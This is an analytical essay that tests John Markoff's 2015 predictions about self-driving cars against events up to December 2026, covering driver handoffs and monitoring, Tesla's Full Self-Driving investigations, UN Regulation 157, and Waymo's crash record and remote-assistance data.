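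In an interview for WJCT's *How Close Are We Really To A Robot-Run Society?*, Markoff asked why engineers should not build "a car that wouldn't crash" instead of a driverless one. His own new car already braked for pedestrians and cyclists if he did not. This approach avoids most of the handoff problem because the person drives all the time and so stays in practice, and in an emergency control passes from the person to a machine that has been monitoring the road continuously.

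Urmson objected that a guardian has to be cautious about stepping in. If a pedestrian might be about to enter the road, a self-driving car can slow down and take another look. A driver-assistance system that did this would brake for no apparent reason, and nobody would buy the car. It must therefore wait until the danger is fairly certain, and it will fail to prevent some crashes. But Urmson also said that a system preventing half of crashes would save about 17,000 American lives a year, so even an imperfect guardian could be very valuable. It cannot, however, give commuters their time back or drive someone who is blind.

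Markoff was not entirely consistent about this. In the same interview, he presented freeway systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises as progress toward the car that would not crash. Those systems leave a person in charge, but they require the same kind of watching that Google's employees failed to do. Avoiding the handoff problem depends more on whether the person is actually driving than on whether they remain in charge.

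### Watching the driver

Most carmakers did not want to remove the driver or stop selling automation, so they tried to keep the driver attentive. Tesla's warnings to hold the wheel had not been enough for Brown, and the company later changed Autopilot to shut off for the rest of the trip if the driver did not pay consistent attention. Rajkumar's test car beeped when the driver's eyes left the road. Audi planned a system that would track head and eye movements and slow the car if the driver's attention wandered.

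Google's trial does not show that such systems fail, because Google mentioned no alarm in its accounts that sounded when a driver looked away. Cameras recorded the drivers, and the threat of losing the car clearly did not deter all of them. An alarm would very likely have interrupted the search for the laptop, but it might have done less for a driver who was facing forward and thinking about something else.

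Miller and colleagues tried improving the warning. Some students got a notice 20 seconds before the handoff, and for some the takeover message also appeared on the tablet, over the film or book. Neither change significantly affected how the students handled the hazard, perhaps because five seconds was already enough in that test.

General Motors had announced that a Cadillac due in the fall of 2016 would almost drive itself on freeways, using a system called Super Cruise. In July 2016 the company confirmed a delay without giving a reason. Its executives had said earlier that they were waiting to perfect ways to make sure the driver watched the road.

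## Supervised cars and driverless taxis, 2018 to December 2026

In a 2015 interview with WJCT to promote his book, Markoff cited Super Cruise and traffic-jam systems from Audi, BMW and Mercedes as a sign that people would come to expect cars they supervised "over the next half-decade." He said that making cars truly self-driving would be "really, really tough," and he did not think it would happen in the next decade.

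He was blunter with Bishop, who had a four-year-old daughter and asked how likely she was to be driving or riding in a fully autonomous vehicle in 12 years, when she would reach driving age. "This is controversial but my sense is zero," Markoff said. He cited the number of unusual situations the software would have to handle, as well as regulation and liability. In the same conversation, he said driverless cars limited to 25 mph might work in a city center, on a campus or in a retirement community. These answers are not quite consistent, since a teenager crossing downtown in such a car would be riding in a fully autonomous vehicle.

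### How well people supervise

General Motors put Super Cruise on sale in 2017. By 2026 Tesla had about 1.1 million customers for Full Self-Driving, according to DSHR's Blog. The version Tesla sells them is partial automation despite its name, and it works on city streets as well as highways.

Elaine Herzberg was the first person hit and killed by a self-driving test car. An Uber car with a safety driver struck her as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

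The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticized Uber for overseeing its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The death strongly supports Markoff's claim about attention, because watching the road was this driver's job. It doesn't show how well drivers respond to takeover requests, since nobody can respond to a warning in a fifth of a second.

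Ordinary drivers get distracted with much less automation than that. DSHR's Blog quotes a finding from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that people were over six times more likely to check their phones after using adaptive cruise control for a month. The finding appears to come from a study by the institute and MIT of 20 volunteers over about four weeks. The sample is small, and "six times" means little without knowing how often they checked their phones before. But adaptive cruise control only manages speed, so these people were looking at their phones while they still had to steer.

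Raffi Krikorian ran Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers on when and how to intervene. He left before the Tempe crash. In a 2026 Atlantic article quoted by DSHR's Blog, he writes that he first used Full Self-Driving only on highways, then tried it on a local road and made it a habit. He had been using the system for three years when, as his Tesla was making a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall.

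Krikorian says his memory is hazy and that part of the account comes from his son, who was in the back seat. He does not know what the system was doing. Rosenthal thinks Krikorian had lost track of the situation, which is plausible but hard to establish from this account. There was so little time that a driver who was watching closely might also have hit the wall.

### Monitoring the driver, and Tesla's record

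The case for driver monitoring is strongest for inattention like that in Tempe. Super Cruise has a camera on the steering column that checks which way the driver is facing, and a similar camera with an alarm would very likely have detected the Uber driver looking down well before the crash. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but it was not connected to an alarm. Monitoring would probably have helped Krikorian less, since he noticed the problem himself and still could not fix it in time.

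Tesla reports more favorable figures, with cars using Full Self-Driving traveling millions of miles between serious incidents. This is some evidence against a strong version of Markoff's argument, because the record would be much worse if drivers usually failed to step in when needed. But the figures cannot show how safe the car would be alone, because every crash that a driver prevents improves the software's apparent record. Comparisons with the average American driver are also unfair if Tesla's cars are newer or spend more of their time on highways.

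Federal investigators have focused on cases in which the software did not prompt the driver to take over. In October 2024 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, began investigating crashes in poor visibility. The alleged defect is that Full Self-Driving fails to detect when its vision has degraded and so does not warn the driver properly. The agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the investigation in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and conditions including sun glare and fog, and that Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes.

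A driver in this situation gets no takeover request and has to notice both that the road is hard to see and that the car has not reacted.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into traffic violations such as running red lights. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story reposted in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the Tesla had entered an intersection on red. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further fatal crashes in which Tesla's automation was reportedly on, but the federal records are heavily redacted. None of these counts gives a crash rate, and the fact that a system was on does not prove that it caused the crash.

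### Ten seconds to take over

Conditional automation (Level 3) was supposed to free drivers from having to keep watch. Audi announced in 2017 that its A8 would offer this in traffic jams at up to 37 mph, but it never activated the feature for customers and abandoned it in 2020. Honda leased 100 Level 3 sedans in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in Nevada and California. Drive Pilot worked on certain highways, at first only in slow traffic, and gave drivers ten seconds to take over.

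Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026 because of low demand and high costs. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes cars with Level 3 systems as "very rare." There are so few that even a crash-free record would prove little. Their commercial failure is also weak evidence for Markoff's view, because buyers may have been unwilling to pay a lot for a feature that worked mainly in traffic jams.

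UN Regulation 157, an international rule on automated lane keeping, requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must escalate its warnings within four seconds and then stop by itself. It normally begins to stop no sooner than ten seconds after the request, with its hazard lights on, and must brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared unless a collision is imminent.

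A car that drives on at speed $v$ for ten seconds and then brakes at rate $a$ covers a distance of

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, this comes to about 200 meters. At 130 km/h, the limit since 2023, it is about 520 meters, nearly three times the range Urmson gave for the sensors on Google's prototype. The car therefore has to avoid a box in the road without the driver's help. The ten seconds are useful mainly for foreseeable events, such as the end of a traffic jam or an approaching exit.

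The regulation largely reflects Markoff's point about surprises and makes a failed handoff survivable. But a car that stops in a highway lane after a failed handoff is still a hazard to whoever is behind it.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars have no human driver to take back control. By the spring of 2026, the company was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, ten times as many as in May 2024. In September, it completed about 1.53 million rides in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By November, it operated in 15 cities.

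Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance on the same kinds of streets, and in 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. There were about three of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

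Waymo chose these comparisons, so its assumptions matter. It assumes that about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because its taxis spend much of their time in busy areas.

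IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion using older data. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. They counted 64 involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on little data. Across all areas, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

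The study also eases an old worry that automated cars brake in ways other drivers do not expect. Most of Google's early accidents were rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on the IIHS study, reports that people rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones.

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and 271 million miles is too few to measure that rate well. There is also little evidence about other places. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways.

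### Asking for help from a distance

Waymo's cars still need human help when they cannot work out what to do. A car can stop somewhere safe and request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises it while it keeps control of the driving. Hubbard reports, from data published by California's Public Utilities Commission, that this happened 161,824 times in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides and about once every 206 miles.

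Such a rate would be alarming if a driver had to take over each time. Rosenthal's imaginary car of 2017 handed over once in 15,000 miles, which he considered dangerous, and Waymo's cars send requests for help about 70 times as often. But a stopped car can wait for advice, unlike a car handing over control at speed. The person giving advice can take a minute to study the camera images, and does not need recent driving practice or a feel for the steering. Other road users may have to wait behind the car.

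Rosenthal put the number of remote operators on duty at about 70 in March 2026. Requests from California average 73 an hour around the clock, so a team of that size could probably handle them. He estimated that Tesla would need almost 2,000 operators to offer the same help to its Full Self-Driving customers, guessing that they use the system 5% as intensively as Waymo uses its taxis. Tesla's customers also take their cars to places without the detailed maps that help a Waymo find somewhere safe to stop.

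Requests for help are difficult to compare across companies because calculating a rate requires mileage. IIHS notes that companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, and that only Waymo volunteers the figure for its driverless cars.

Remote assistance, like a takeover request, works only if the car recognizes that it needs help. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no collision or injuries.

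Markoff told Bishop in 2015 that changing roads were a "huge challenge" that had received little publicity. Urmson had worried about shifted lanes even earlier, and construction stopped Google's car during its Nevada driving test in 2012. Changing roads were still a problem in 2026, and they are a worse one on freeways, where a car that can't interpret the road has fewer safe places to stop. Waymo withdrew from freeways in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the second there in 2026.

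### Tesla's driverless taxis

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial taxi service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The same day, the agency opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards. In October, the agency began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the number of these vehicles at about 1,000, including both Cybercabs and Model Ys, and lists no crashes related to the complaint.

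Rosenthal wrote in March that Tesla's earlier Austin service, which had safety monitors on board, crashed six times as often as human-driven taxis. That comparison is uncertain because the service was small and Tesla does not publish mileage as Waymo does. The Cybercab's safety without a monitor is even less certain after only three months.

Tesla's technology also differs in relying on cameras alone and on a single "end-to-end" AI system that turns their images directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that cars detect their surroundings much better with cameras, lasers and radar together, and that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard. Waymo would benefit if regulators agreed, but the federal investigation into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility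 gives his point about sensors some independent support.

### How the forecasts turned out

Markoff was right that supervised cars would arrive by 2020. Tesla and General Motors were both selling cars that steered and braked on freeways before his deadline, and such systems are now common. He forecast that drivers would supervise the cars, but did not promise that they would do it well.

His prediction that there would be no truly self-driving cars by 2025 was right for privately owned cars but wrong for taxis, though the verdict depends on what he meant by "truly." Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, five years after he spoke. But he was discussing what Tesla, General Motors and the German carmakers would sell, and at the end of 2025 none of them sold a car that made a driver unnecessary.

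**The prediction of a "zero" chance for Bishop's daughter** proved wrong before its 2027 deadline. She is now about 15, and Waymo began letting 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix ride alone in 2025. Her actual chances depend heavily on where she lives. They are small in most of the country but good in 15 cities. Markoff correctly identified many of the obstacles, but he seems to have underestimated how much a company could do by choosing its streets, mapping them in advance and keeping people on call.

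Markoff's best forecast about driverless cars was that slow ones would operate in city centers, but it was too cautious. Waymo's taxis cover whole metropolitan areas and are not limited to 25 mph. In December 2026, after the freeway ban, they were again driving only on surface streets, which is closer to what Markoff described than Waymo had planned.
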